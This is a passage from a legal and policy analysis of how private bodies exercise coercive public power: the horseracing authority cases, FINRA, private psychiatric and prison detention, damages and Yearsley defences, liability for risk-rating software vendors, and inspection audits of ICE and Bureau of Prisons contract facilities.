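The third reason is that the challengers had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written rather than a particular use of it. To win, they had to show that the law would be invalid in every circumstance, so one valid use was enough to defeat them. The Sixth Circuit found one in ordinary disciplinary cases that the FTC can review, and it left harder questions for challenges based on the facts of an actual case.

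The US government defends this ruling in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), using the example of a rule that limits how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop. The Authority watches a video of the race and finds a violation, and the FTC later watches the same video and decides for itself. On the government's account, the Authority's finding is in effect a recommendation that the FTC can accept or reject.

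This example suits the government's case because nobody searches a barn or questions anyone, and the evidence is as good a month later. But it leaves out the penalty's effect on the jockey during the appeal. If the FTC suspends the penalty until it decides, the Authority's ruling works much like a recommendation. Otherwise, the jockey may miss races because of a ruling that the FTC later rejects, and those races can't be rerun. The FCC's corporation never affected anyone in this way, because its forecasts had no force until the FCC adopted them.

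Sauer and colleagues also say that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. Two days after the Sixth Circuit ruled, the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to get the FTC's permission before doing either. The government treats the rule as proof that the FTC can tighten control when it chooses. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning implies that the FTC had no power to make the rule. As the brief describes it, the rule also leaves searches, charges and fines unchanged, and those are the steps behind most of the cases Duncan describes. The Authority's website listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings by June 2026.

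The Sixth Circuit's position looks stronger on the question it was asked, because the test for a facial challenge is severe and the crop example comes close to defeating this one. The Fifth Circuit answers that the challengers object to where Congress put the power, a defect present in every use of it. That answer is coherent, but it depends on treating even a provisional and quickly suspended ruling as an exercise of federal power. The Fifth Circuit's account of what happens to people between the first search and the FTC's decision, however, seems much closer to the facts.

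### The petitions to the Supreme Court

The losing side in each case asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Oklahoma and its allies petitioned against the Sixth Circuit's ruling in May 2026, and the Authority and the federal government filed separate petitions against the Fifth Circuit's in August. The government wants the justices to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition until they have decided that case. It argues that the appeals courts agree about the Authority's rule-making, which Oklahoma also attacks, and disagree only about enforcement. The justices were due to consider the horseracing petitions in early December 2026.

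If the justices refuse to hear the cases, the Authority's enforcement powers will be unconstitutional in Texas and valid in Kentucky. Enforcement already varied by state after the June ruling. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, the Act remained in effect in general, but an injunction prevented the Authority from enforcing it in Louisiana, and Texas tracks could not send broadcasts of their races out of state. The Eighth Circuit, which had upheld the Act in 2024 before the Supreme Court sent all three cases back for reconsideration, had not yet ruled again.

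Another petition, from the Texas company Gulf Coast Racing, raises a different question under the Appointments Clause, the constitutional provision on how the government appoints its officers. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this claim because the Authority is a private body that the government neither created nor controls. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the clause applies to anyone who holds significant federal power on a continuing basis, whoever employs them. Volokh, who doubts that privatisation is wrong in principle, helped draft the brief that Cato filed.

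If this argument succeeded, the President, a court or the head of a department would have to appoint the Authority's directors. That would partly answer the objection about who decides, but a properly appointed director could still suspend a trainer months before the FTC reviewed the case.

### Expulsion before review

The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a narrower approach in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of breaking an order to stop certain practices, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. A brokerage generally cannot deal with the public without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion would in practice have put Alpine out of business. The expulsion would also have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

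The majority thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that this violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It barred FINRA from putting an expulsion into effect until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine's time to request review had run out, but it let the hearing go ahead. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA was probably using executive power that belongs to the government. The ruling was preliminary and governed only what FINRA could do while the case continued. Alpine sought broader relief from the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in June 2025, a few weeks before it decided *Consumers' Research*.

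The majority could limit its ruling to expulsions because they are harder to undo than fines. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends a fine, so the firm keeps its money until the SEC has reviewed the case. Even without that rule, the SEC could order a refund. The SEC can also cancel an expulsion, but by then the firm may have lost customers and staff who would not come back.

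Many of the horseracing penalties are closer to expulsion than to a fine. A trainer suspended for two years loses two seasons and possibly the owners who send horses to be trained. If courts applied the D.C. Circuit's reasoning to horse racing, they might let the Authority collect refundable fines before review but make it wait for the FTC before enforcing a long ban. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, both the fines and the ban would be invalid because the FTC did not supervise the investigation or the charge. The Sixth Circuit would consider individual cases as they arose, and Serpe is pressing a private nondelegation claim in federal court.

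The D.C. Circuit's approach best serves the aim of correction because it requires prior approval only where later review cannot undo the harm. Its weakness is that someone must decide which penalties are that serious. A $55,000 fine might force a small stable to close, and a refund two years later would not reopen it.

### From bans to locked rooms

None of these rulings concerns a prison or detention centre, and they would not apply to one in quite the same way. The doctrine covers only federal power, and most US prisoners are in state custody, where a challenger would have to rely on state law or other constitutional rights. A federal agency that hires a detention company also usually has more control over it than the FTC has over the Authority. The agency chooses whom to detain, writes the contract, and can end the contract or move the detainees elsewhere. It can also use the contract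 to require its advance approval for every long isolation, whereas on the Fifth Circuit's reading the FTC would need an act of Congress to gain a similar power over the Authority.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning could support either result in the isolation case. The company would probably look subordinate as an organisation, since the agency has the kinds of power that Duncan found missing in the FTC. But the contract manager's Monday review of the isolation decision looks very much like the FTC's review of a penalty, because the guard had already used force on the government's behalf, as the car enthusiasts do when they stop a driver. A court would have to decide whether to judge subordination by the relationship as a whole or by each serious use of power within it, and the horseracing cases do not settle this.

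The D.C. Circuit's reasoning seems to apply more directly. Two days in an isolation room do less damage than closing a business, but they are even harder to undo. A later inspection may show that the guard was wrong, and a damages claim may bring some money, but neither shortens the isolation. There is also less time to prevent it. Alpine had lawyers and could ask a court to intervene before FINRA expelled it, whereas a detainee isolated on Friday evening cannot realistically obtain a stay by Saturday.

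The D.C. Circuit's remedy would still need changing for custody. FINRA could wait for the SEC without putting anyone in physical danger, but a guard who sees two detainees fighting has to separate them at once. A workable version would let staff act in an emergency and require an official's agreement soon afterwards, much as the German judges accepted for nurses in Hesse. That would excuse the first hours of the isolation but probably not all 48 hours. Under *Consumers' Research*, though, the company would be subordinate even if the official agreed by telephone without asking any questions.

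### Why software falls outside the doctrine

When an official signs a decision based on a tool's output, there is formally no delegation, so the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply. The vendor is in much the same position as the corporation that supplies the FCC with forecasts. Its product has no legal effect until an official acts on it, and under *Consumers' Research* the official need not examine it closely. Whether officials who approve outputs this way catch the tool's errors is a separate question.

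The doctrine fits the risk-rating case even less well, because the police official there would normally work for a city or a state. If the official were a federal immigration officer, the woman's lawyer could try one argument from *Consumers' Research*. The Court relied partly on the fact that the FCC's corporation made no policy and was, in its words, "just doing arithmetic". A vendor that sets the threshold for high risk does more than arithmetic, because the threshold is in effect a policy. But the corporation's limited role was only one of the Court's reasons, and the government would reply that an officer must sign the order before anyone is detained.

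An agency could also let a system act without an official, for example by sending penalty notices automatically. The government would probably say that it approved the notices when it adopted the system. That would be plausible if officials chose the settings and could change them, since the notices would then resemble the result of a general rule. It would be much less plausible if the vendor could update the model without asking, because the vendor could then change whom the government penalises without any official's agreement.

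## Damages, prosecution and the duty to prevent harm

After a coercive decision, an agency can review it, the person subjected to it can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges. If the threat of lawsuits and prosecution worries a company enough, its guards may behave well even when no official is watching, and the state could supervise them less. Germany relied partly on this argument when it defended itself before the European Court of Human Rights, in the case of a young woman whom a private clinic had locked up for some 20 months.

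### Why later sanctions did not protect Waltraud Storck

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Storck v. Germany* (2005), Waltraud Storck's father had her admitted to a locked ward at a private psychiatric clinic in Bremen in July 1977, after serious conflicts at home. She was 18, an adult with no guardian, and she never signed the admission form. German law required a judge's order to confine anyone who did not consent, and the clinic never obtained one. Staff gave her strong antipsychotic drugs and tied her up when she tried to escape. In March 1979 she got out, but the police took her back by force without asking what right the clinic had to hold her, and she stayed there another month.

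Storck sued the clinic in 1997 and won, but an appeal court overturned the judgment. It held that she had known all along that she was there against her will, so the three-year limit on her claim had expired. It also held that she had implicitly agreed to a contract for treatment. The European judges pointed out that these findings contradict each other, and that the appeal court had ignored her heavy medication and the eleven years after 1980 in which she could not speak.

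Germany lost on three grounds. The police had helped to detain her, the appeal court had applied the law on compensation without proper regard to her right to liberty, and the state had failed in its positive obligation to protect her from the clinic. On the last of these, the government listed the protections that German law offered, and the judges found that none of them had done enough for her:

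| Protection | Why it fell short |
| --- | --- |
| A judge had to order any confinement without consent | The clinic never asked for an order |
| Health authorities supervised how clinics carried out these orders | With no order, they had nothing to supervise |
| A private clinic needed a state licence | Checks made for a licence are not regular supervision of whether each patient should be there |
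| Commissions visited psychiatric hospitals | The law creating them took effect three months after she left |
| Wrongful detention carried up to ten years in prison, and victims could claim damages | These measures came afterwards, and she could not get outside help while the clinic held and drugged her |

The judges accepted that the criminal penalty had some deterrent effect. But given the importance of liberty, they did not think that "such retrospective measures alone" effectively protected someone so vulnerable. Private psychiatric institutions need a licence and "competent supervision on a regular basis" of the reasons for confinement and treatment, especially when they hold people without a court order.

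The judges objected to a system whose only working checks came after the whole detention was over, so the ruling does not bar all reliance on checks after the event. A health officer who visited in the second month of Storck's stay would also have been checking after the fact, but could have spared her the other 18 months. The judges also based their reasoning on her inability to seek help, so a state could argue that it owes less protection to someone with a telephone and a lawyer.

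Prior approval also failed in this case. German law required it, but the clinic could ignore the requirement because no public body checked the people in the locked ward against the orders on file. Even when an official must agree first, someone still needs to check fairly soon that the official was asked.

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that checks whether states carry out the court's judgments, recorded Germany's response in *Storck against Germany* (2007). Germany reported paying Storck €75,000 for the harm and €18,315 for costs in October 2005, 26 years after she left the clinic. Nobody could be prosecuted, because the time limit had run out by the time she could speak again. The reforms did more for later patients. Since 2000, Bremen's visiting commission has had the power to enter, at least once a year, every institution that keeps patients against their will,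 and patients can write to lawyers, courts and the commission without staff reading the letters.

### What the UN committee requires

Storck's clinic had no state authority to detain her, whereas the company in the isolation case does. *General comment No. 35* (2014), from the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, holds a state responsible for what private bodies do when it lets them arrest or detain people. It requires the state to limit those powers rigorously, keep "strict and effective control" over their use, and provide effective remedies if unlawful detention happens anyway, so paying compensation does not excuse a lack of control. The Committee also treats solitary confinement as a possible further deprivation of liberty for someone already in custody, so the man in the isolation case could complain about those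 two days separately from his detention as a whole.

The UN Human Rights Committee had applied the principle to a private prison a decade earlier, in *Mr. Carlos Cabal and Mr. Marco Pasini Bertran v. Australia* (2003). Australia had held the two Mexican men, while they fought extradition, in a prison that the company Group 4 ran for the state of Victoria. They complained, among other things, that staff had shut them together for an hour in a triangular cage about the size of a telephone booth. The Committee held that a state keeps its obligations when it contracts out work that involves force and detention, so Australia was accountable for Group 4's treatment of inmates.

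According to Remedy Australia's *Cabal & Pasini v Australia*, the Committee upheld only the two men's complaint about the cage and said that both should receive compensation. Australia promised to prevent a repeat but refused to pay. The Committee called this response unsatisfactory, but it has no power to enforce its views. Human rights law is clear about who is responsible for a private prison, but someone who wants damages usually has to go to a national court.

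### Whom a prisoner can sue in the United States

In US courts, a claim that a private guard violated the Constitution depends heavily on which government hired the company. For state prisons, a federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. Congress has passed no equivalent for federal custody. Since *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court has allowed some damages claims directly under the Constitution, but it has become very reluctant to extend them.

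In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a Tennessee prisoner said that a private company's guards had put him in restraints that were much too tight. Public guards could have claimed qualified immunity, which defeats a damages claim unless the officer broke clearly established law. By five votes to four, the Court refused this protection to the company's guards. Immunity exists partly so that fear of lawsuits doesn't make officials timid, and the majority thought that competition already discouraged timidity. A firm risks losing its contract to a rival if its guards are too timid, and pays damages and higher insurance premiums if they are too rough. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, doubted that there was much of a market when public officials are the only customers and spend other people's money. His objection weakens the majority's account of deterrence, though it doesn't obviously justify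 immunity.

Prisoners in federal custody have fewer constitutional claims. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), a man with a heart condition had a heart attack after staff at a privately run halfway house made him climb the stairs to his fifth-floor room. The Court held that he could not sue the company under the Constitution, since the purpose of *Bivens* was to deter individual officers and he had other remedies, such as an ordinary negligence claim. Prisoners still seemed able to sue individual guards, but *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012) removed most of those claims too. Pollard had broken both elbows in a privately run federal prison and said that staff had handled his injuries cruelly. The Court held that he had to rely on state tort law, the ordinary law of injuries, wherever it typically covers such conduct.

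State tort law provides an adequate remedy for injuries such as an untreated broken elbow. A remedy is less certain for the man in the isolation case, because he was already lawfully in custody and suffered no physical injury. He would have to persuade a court that locking a detainee in a smaller room for no good reason is a wrong in itself.

### A defence, but no immunity

The company that ran Pollard's prison, now called the GEO Group, lost a Supreme Court case in February 2026 about a different kind of protection. GEO runs a detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that holds people during immigration proceedings. Alejandro Menocal was detained there for a few months in 2014 and then sued GEO on behalf of the centre's detainees.

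Menocal challenged two policies described in Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court, published by FindLaw. Under the first, detainees had to clean the common areas without pay, and those who refused faced penalties that escalated to as much as 72 hours in solitary confinement. Under the second, detainees could do other work, such as cooking and laundry, for $1 a day. He argued that the cleaning policy broke a federal ban on forced labour, and that the $1 policy unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law.

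GEO answered that it was only following ICE's instructions. It relied on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which a government contractor built dikes in the Missouri River that washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Court held that the contractor was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had kept to its instructions. The trial judge in Menocal's case found that ICE's contract had not told GEO to adopt these rules and that GEO had developed them independently, and therefore ordered a trial.

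GEO tried to appeal at once. US litigants normally have to wait for a final judgment, but they can appeal some rulings earlier if a later appeal could not put them right. The standard example is a ruling that denies immunity from suit, because immunity is a right not to face trial, and an appeal after trial comes too late to protect it. So the justices had to decide whether *Yearsley* gives contractors an immunity or only a defence.

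All nine agreed that it is not an immunity. Kagan's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Someone who claims immunity need not show that the conduct was lawful. Someone who raises a defence argues that it was.
2. *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if the government's authorisation was valid and the contractor stayed within it, and therefore only if the contractor acted lawfully.
3. So *Yearsley* is a defence, and an appeal after the trial can correct any mistake about it.

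She added that the government's immunity does not extend to those who act on its behalf. Justice Samuel Alito reached the same result because he thought an immediate appeal would not protect an important enough public interest, though he accepted that damages suits could make contractors somewhat too timid.

A company can rely on the defence when it follows a specific and lawful order, but has to answer for the result when it makes a delegated decision at its own discretion. That seems right, since officials supervise discretionary decisions least. The defence also gives companies a reason to ask for clear written instructions, which might bring more decisions back to officials.

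It could also lead agencies to write instructions that protect the company. Truthdig's *Is ICE Forcing Detainees to Work Without Pay?* reports that in June 2026 ICE revised its detention standards to state that detainees in the work programme are not entitled to wages. Critics saw a loophole for contractors. How much the change helps contractors depends on the second half of the *Yearsley* test, under which an agency cannot validly authorise what the law forbids. ICE may be able to shield a company from a wage claim this way, but it could not lawfully order forced labour.

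### Twelve years for a 72-hour penalty

Menocal filed his complaint in October 2014. In 2018 an appeals court let the case proceed for about 60,000 people, and his lawyers said it had gone to that court four times, according to CBS News' *ICE contractor GEO Group in Aurora reaches settlement in lawsuit*. After losing in the Supreme Court, GEO asked the trial judge in April 2026 to pause the case for another appeal, Law360 reported. Koo (2026) reports in *Detainees Push Back On GEO's Bid To Pause Labor Suit* that in September the detainees were opposing a further request for a pause.

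The parties settled on 2 November 2026, the day jury selection was due to begin. The settlement, which a judge must still approve, covers people detained between 2004 and 2014, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Settlement agreement reached in lawsuit against immigrant detention facility about forced labor* (2026). The parties have not published the terms, and GEO has not admitted liability. IBTimes UK's *ICE Contractor Accused of Threatening Detainees With Solitary Confinement* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed any change to GEO's policies.

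None of this could have worked as a check for someone in the centre. A detainee who refused to clean in 2014 risked three days in solitary confinement, and the lawsuit took twelve years. Anyone detained in 2004 has waited 22 years, and the lawyers now have to find former detainees, many of whom the government has presumably deported. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether threatening people with solitary confinement to make them clean amounted to forced labour. Another company with a similar policy now knows that it can't avoid a trial by calling itself the government's agent, but it still doesn't know whether it would lose that trial.

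A parallel case in Washington state went further than the one in Colorado, where the judge had thrown out the minimum-wage claim because detainees were not employees under that state's law. Washington's attorney general sued GEO in 2017 over the $1 rate at its centre in Tacoma, and detainees brought their own claim. The courts ordered GEO to pay $23.2 million in total, including $5.95 million in gains that a judge found it had made unfairly, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. An appeals court upheld the award in January 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Private Prison Operator Fails to Undo $23 Million Verdict* (2025).

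GEO has asked the Supreme Court to hear the Washington case, and the docket in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Ugochukwu Nwauzor* (2026) showed no decision as of late November. The federal government, which includes the agency that is supposed to supervise GEO, supports the company in this case, according to *US Backs Geo's Challenge To Washington Wage Law Ruling* (Lotshaw, 2026). It had supported Menocal on the narrow question of immunity.

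In November 2026 GEO sold the Tacoma centre to the government for $453 million and kept a ten-year contract to run it. In FOX 13 Seattle's *WA's Tacoma ICE detention center sold for $453M, GEO group stays* (2026), a campaigner says the company and the government passed the blame back and forth like a "hot potato". The damages award is about a twentieth of the sale price, which is enough for a finance director to notice but probably won't change how the company does business unless several states follow Washington.

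### Suing the company behind the software

A software vendor is harder to hold liable than a prison company, because its staff don't use physical force on anyone. Suppose the woman in the risk-rating case seeks compensation for her nine days in detention. The police official may have qualified immunity and will say that relying on approved software was reasonable. The vendor will say that the official made the decision. If she sues the vendor for negligence, she has to show that it owed a duty of care to people it had never dealt with, and that its mistake, more than the official's haste, caused her detention. If she sues it under the Constitution, she has to show that it was acting for the state.

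In *Cahoo v. SAS*, the best-known attempt to hold vendors liable, Michigan residents sued state agency officials and the companies that helped build the state's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. The system had wrongly penalised thousands of people, and the residents argued that it had taken their property without due process. The trial judge allowed constitutional claims against the companies to go forward, and in 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that the officials could not claim qualified immunity at that early stage. But in 2023 it ruled for the defendants, and the case ended without any court ordering a vendor to pay.

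Residents who sued the state did better. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let them claim damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. The state could not plausibly say that someone else had imposed the penalties. In the other case, which involved several companies and officials, each claimant had to connect her own loss to a particular defendant's part of the system.

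Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, argue in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that vendors should be liable under the Constitution when their systems directly influence government decisions. They start from cases in which governments told courts that they could not explain or fix software they had bought. The official does not understand the decision, and the Constitution does not bind the company that does, so nobody is held responsible. Crawford and Schultz would close this gap with the existing tests for state action, under which a private party can count as a state actor if it performs a traditional public function, if the state compelled its conduct, or if it acted jointly with officials.

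Their argument is strongest when the software in effect makes the decision and the official only signs it. It is weaker when the official weighs the output, because the vendor is then more like an expert witness or a textbook publisher. Courts have also applied these tests strictly. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, even though public money paid for nearly all of its work.

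Crawford and Schultz's proposal would leave gaps even if it were fully adopted. A constitutional due process claim generally requires more than carelessness, so a vendor that failed to test how its tool handles people who share a name could win even if it were treated as a state actor. Section 1983 does not cover tools that federal agencies use, and *Malesko* blocks constitutional damages against companies working for those agencies. The proposal would therefore help least in federal immigration detention. However, if the reasoning in *Richardson* applied, vendors would have no qualified immunity and would be easier to sue than the officials who use their products.

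### How much a lawsuit can do

Liability still does some things that inspection cannot. The victim can start a claim without an official's agreement, which matters when the government sides with the contractor. A claim can also force the other side to release documents. The Bremen clinic refused Storck's repeated requests for her medical file and gave her access only in February 1997, less than two weeks after she went to court. In Menocal's case, a judge found from evidence gathered before trial that GEO had written the cleaning rules itself. Victims can also win compensation, whereas inspectors can only criticise the company.

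Deterrence is the hardest benefit to judge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company saves $200 in staff time whenever its guards isolate someone instead of calming an argument down, and that it loses $25,000 in damages and legal fees whenever a claim succeeds. Liability then makes wrongful isolation unprofitable only if at least one victim in 125 wins. Few victims of a two-day isolation are likely to sue, and fewer to win. A lawyer who takes a third of a $5,000 award earns less than $1,700, for a case that may depend on whether the court believes the detainee or the guards' own records. A prisoner who sues from inside a US jail or prison also faces a 1996 federal law that bars most claims for purely mental harm and caps the legal fees the other side must pay.

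Criminal charges would affect the guard personally, while a payment by the company may not. But a prosecutor must be willing to bring the case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, usually with other guards as the main witnesses. In Storck's case, the maximum penalty was ten years in prison throughout her confinement, but that threat did not lead to her earlier release.

This suggests that liability works best against written policies that affect many people over a long time. GEO's cleaning rule was on paper, applied to everyone and could support a single claim for tens of thousands of detainees. Continuing discretion instead produces cases that involve one detainee, one evening and a brief log entry. Software could produce either kind of case. If a vendor sets the threshold for high risk too low, thousands of people have the same complaint and can share the cost of proving it. The woman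 whose record the software confused with somebody else's would probably have to sue alone.

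## What inspection and contract monitoring have achieved in private custody

Few people will sue over two days in an isolation room, so the state's inspectors and contract managers have to catch most wrongs of that size. They can act without a victim willing to complain or a lawyer who expects to be paid. But their work changes what guards do only if they notice the wrong and someone makes the company correct it. US auditors have closely examined both detection and correction in immigration detention.

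### Two teams in the same 29 buildings

In September 2017 ICE held about 35,000 people in 211 facilities. Companies owned some of them, and many were county jails that also held their own inmates. Walsh reports in *Legal Accountability for Private Prison Companies Operating ICE Detention Facilities* that by July 2023 more than 90% of ICE detainees were in buildings that companies owned or ran.

Two groups inspected these facilities. The Nakamoto Group, a private firm that ICE hired, visited about 100 a year. Three to five inspectors usually had three days to check 39 to 42 standards, made up of more than 650 requirements, and to interview 85 to 100 detainees. ICE's Office of Detention Oversight (ODO), which is separate from the branch that runs detention, sent six or seven people to check only 15 or 16 core standards. It made about 30 visits a year, so it might visit a given facility once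 in three years.

*ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities Do Not Lead to Sustained Compliance* (2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, compared inspections by ICE's Office of Detention Oversight (ODO) with those by Nakamoto, a private contractor. In fiscal year 2016, both teams inspected the same 29 facilities. ODO found 475 deficiencies and Nakamoto found 209, although ODO checked fewer than half as many standards. The teams visited at different times and may have counted deficiencies differently, but those differences probably don't explain a gap that large.

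DHS OIG also watched two inspections by each team. Nakamoto's inspectors mostly talked to groups of detainees in front of the guards. They chose whom to talk to by first asking who spoke English, and on one occasion a guard translated. At one facility, an inspector recorded being able to reach the inspector general's hotline from several units on a day when the telephones were blocking every toll-free number. ODO's inspectors interviewed about 30 detainees one at a time, away from staff, with telephone interpreters where needed. Four inspections, picked by the auditors' judgement, can't show how typical any of this was. But ICE employees seemed to think it was typical, and described Nakamoto's inspections as "very, very, very difficult to fail".

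Both teams announced their visits in advance. ICE field staff told the auditors that managers could change their practices for a few days to pass.

### What happened to the faults they found

Inspection and monitoring got some problems fixed. Facilities corrected 106 of the 475 deficiencies found by ICE's Office of Detention Oversight while the inspectors were still on site. During the visits that the auditors watched, facilities repaired broken telephones and stopped charging detainees for medical care. ICE also stationed its own managers at 54 facilities, where they recorded 6,216 deficiencies in the 2017 fiscal year and resolved 4,331. Those managers could not order corrections, so they had to persuade the facility or the local ICE office.

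Faults tended to persist when a facility did not want to fix them. After each inspection, ICE's headquarters sent a list of faults to the local field office, which had 55 days to reply with corrections. Field offices answered 8 of the 20 lists that followed ODO inspections in 2015, and 12 of 25 in 2016. One facility barred detainees from helping each other with legal papers, which the standards allow, and told ICE that it would keep its policy. Several facilities continued to strip-search every new arrival after inspectors had recorded the practice, although the standards require a reasonable suspicion that the person is hiding something. A strip search is a coercive act that takes a few minutes and cannot be undone, so the inspections at these facilities did not protect people who arrived later.

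ICE could have cut its payments to contractors over such refusals. DHS OIG's *ICE Does Not Fully Use Contracting Tools to Hold Detention Facility Contractors Accountable* (2019) examines how ICE used that power at the 106 facilities that had contracts or agreements directly with it. Between October 2015 and June 2018, inspectors and on-site managers recorded 14,003 deficiencies at these facilities, and ICE deducted money from its payments twice. One deduction followed three years of repeated failures, mainly in health care. The other enforced a Labor Department order about unpaid wages and was unrelated to any recorded deficiency. Together they came to about $3.9 million of the more than $3 billion ICE paid, or roughly 0.13 percent.

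The auditors found several reasons for this. Only 28 of the 106 contracts included the plan that explains how to issue a formal notice and recommend a deduction. DHS OIG asked 11 of the officials who oversee contracts whether they could issue a notice without that plan. Five thought they could, two thought they couldn't, two thought they could but without seeking a penalty, and two didn't know. These officials also worked for the local field offices that ran detention day to day. Two of them told the auditors they hesitated to report violations because they feared retaliation from their managers. Three field offices restricted visits to the facilities. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later looked at 12 field offices, and contract overseers in eight of them raised concerns, including about supervisors who limited their use of enforcement tools.

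ICE also excused facilities from its standards, approving 65 of 68 waiver requests between September 2016 and July 2018. Of those 65 waivers, 62 had no end date. One waiver let a private facility use CS gas, a form of tear gas, instead of the pepper spray that the standards permit. According to the request, CS gas is ten times more toxic than pepper spray.

The figure of 14,003 combines failures to report sexual assaults with much smaller faults, and most of the 106 facilities were local jails, some of them run by companies. ICE imposed hardly any penalties, so the record can't show that they don't work. It does show that a company in this system had almost no financial reason to fear an inspector's report, which undermines deterrence however many faults inspectors found.

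### A warning that seemed to work

Better evidence about penalties comes from the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which runs federal prisons and for many years also placed some prisoners in company-run ones. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) describes D. Ray James, a Georgia prison run by GEO, where prisoners assaulted staff 114 times in the 2012 fiscal year. The Bureau sent the prison 47 formal notices of concern that year, more than double the number any other contract prison received in any year the review covered. In autumn 2012 it issued a cure notice, which warns a contractor that the government is close to ending the contract. GEO replaced some of the prison's personnel, and in the 2014 fiscal year the prison recorded one assault on staff.

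This evidence comes from one prison after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway, and staff may have recorded fewer of the incidents that occurred. GEO also had its own reasons to stop prisoners from attacking its employees, and those employees had good reason to report the attacks. A threat to end the contract may do less to reduce guards' use of force on prisoners, since the guards would be reporting on themselves. Still, the case suggests that supervision after the fact can change a company's conduct when the company believes it could lose the contract.

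### Monitors inside the building

The Bureau kept two monitors at each contract prison, who worked through a checklist of about 70 steps every month. None of the health steps required them to check whether prisoners had received basic care. One prison lacked a full-time doctor for eight months, and the monitors marked it compliant on every health step. Specialists conducting the Bureau's annual review then found 11 deficiencies in its health services, six of them repeated from the year before.

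DOJ OIG visited three contract prisons and found that two of them, Dalby and Eden in Texas, put all new arrivals in segregation because the ordinary wings were full. The average stay was 20 days at one and 21 at the other. Of the 100 men in Eden's segregation unit when the auditors came, 71 were waiting for an ordinary bed. They had broken no rule but lived under the same restrictions as men who had. They left their cells only in handcuffs, got an hour of exercise five times a week and could make few phone calls. Both wardens thought this was bad practice, but the Bureau of Prisons had not cited either prison for it.

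The monitors had little reason to object, because the Bureau had helped to cause the problem. Both the Bureau and the companies had read the contracts to mean that segregation cells counted as ordinary beds. The Bureau kept sending prisoners to fill them, and the companies had no right to refuse. The practice ended after the inspector general wrote to the Bureau's director, who had the men moved and banned such placements in all 14 contracts. An outside auditor therefore stopped something that insiders had treated as normal, but only after men had already spent three weeks in segregation.

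The best-documented British case is Brook House, an immigration removal centre beside Gatwick Airport that G4S ran for the Home Office. In 2017 a custody officer there, Callum Tulley, secretly filmed his colleagues for the BBC. The Brook House Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Kate Eves, reported in September 2023. It identified 19 incidents during five months of 2017 with credible evidence of treatment that could breach the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. In one, an officer put his hands around a distressed man's neck and threatened to put him to sleep. Staff did not record this as a use of force.

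Home Office contract staff worked in the building, a board of volunteer monitors visited regularly, and the prisons inspectorate had given the centre a broadly favourable assessment after a visit in late 2016. All of them depended heavily on what staff wrote down and what detainees were prepared to report. Their role was to check the company's work, not to stand on the wing with the power to stop a restraint. The Inquiry covered one centre and had no state-run centre to compare it with, so it can't show that companies are more violent. It is strong evidence about how well monitoring detects mistreatment, because the film showed events that the official records had left out. The inspectorate later added confidential interviews with detainees and staff to its inspections of removal centres.

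### Contract prisons against federal prisons

DOJ OIG also compared 14 contract prisons with 14 of the Bureau's own to see whether the contract prisons were more dangerous. The two groups were matched roughly on size, location and security level, and the comparison covered fiscal years 2011 to 2014. The contract prisons did worse on six of the eight groups of measures and better on drug tests and sexual misconduct.

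| Measure, per 10,000 prisoners | Contract prisons | Federal prisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assaults on other prisoners, per month | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Assaults on staff, per month | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Weapons found, per month | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Guilty findings on serious disciplinary charges, per month | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| Prisoners' formal complaints about staff, per month | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Positive drug tests, per month | 2.1 | 3.4 |
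| Allegations of sexual misconduct by staff, per year | 9 | 15 |

The contract prisons also had 101 full or partial lockdowns, in which staff confine prisoners to their quarters, compared with 11 in the federal prisons. However, prisoners in the federal prisons made more formal complaints overall.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two groups of prisons held different populations. About 72% of prisoners in the contract prisons were Mexican citizens, while only about 12% of those in the selected federal prisons were foreign citizens. The auditors did not adjust for this and said they couldn't measure its effect. GEO Group, which ran several of the contract prisons, called the comparison "apples to oranges". It has an obvious interest, but the objection is fair. Many of the measures also depend on how hard staff look. Contract prisons confiscated 4,849 mobile phones and the federal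 prisons 400. The difference could come from more phones, more searches or both. Two prisons accounted for 82% of the contract total.

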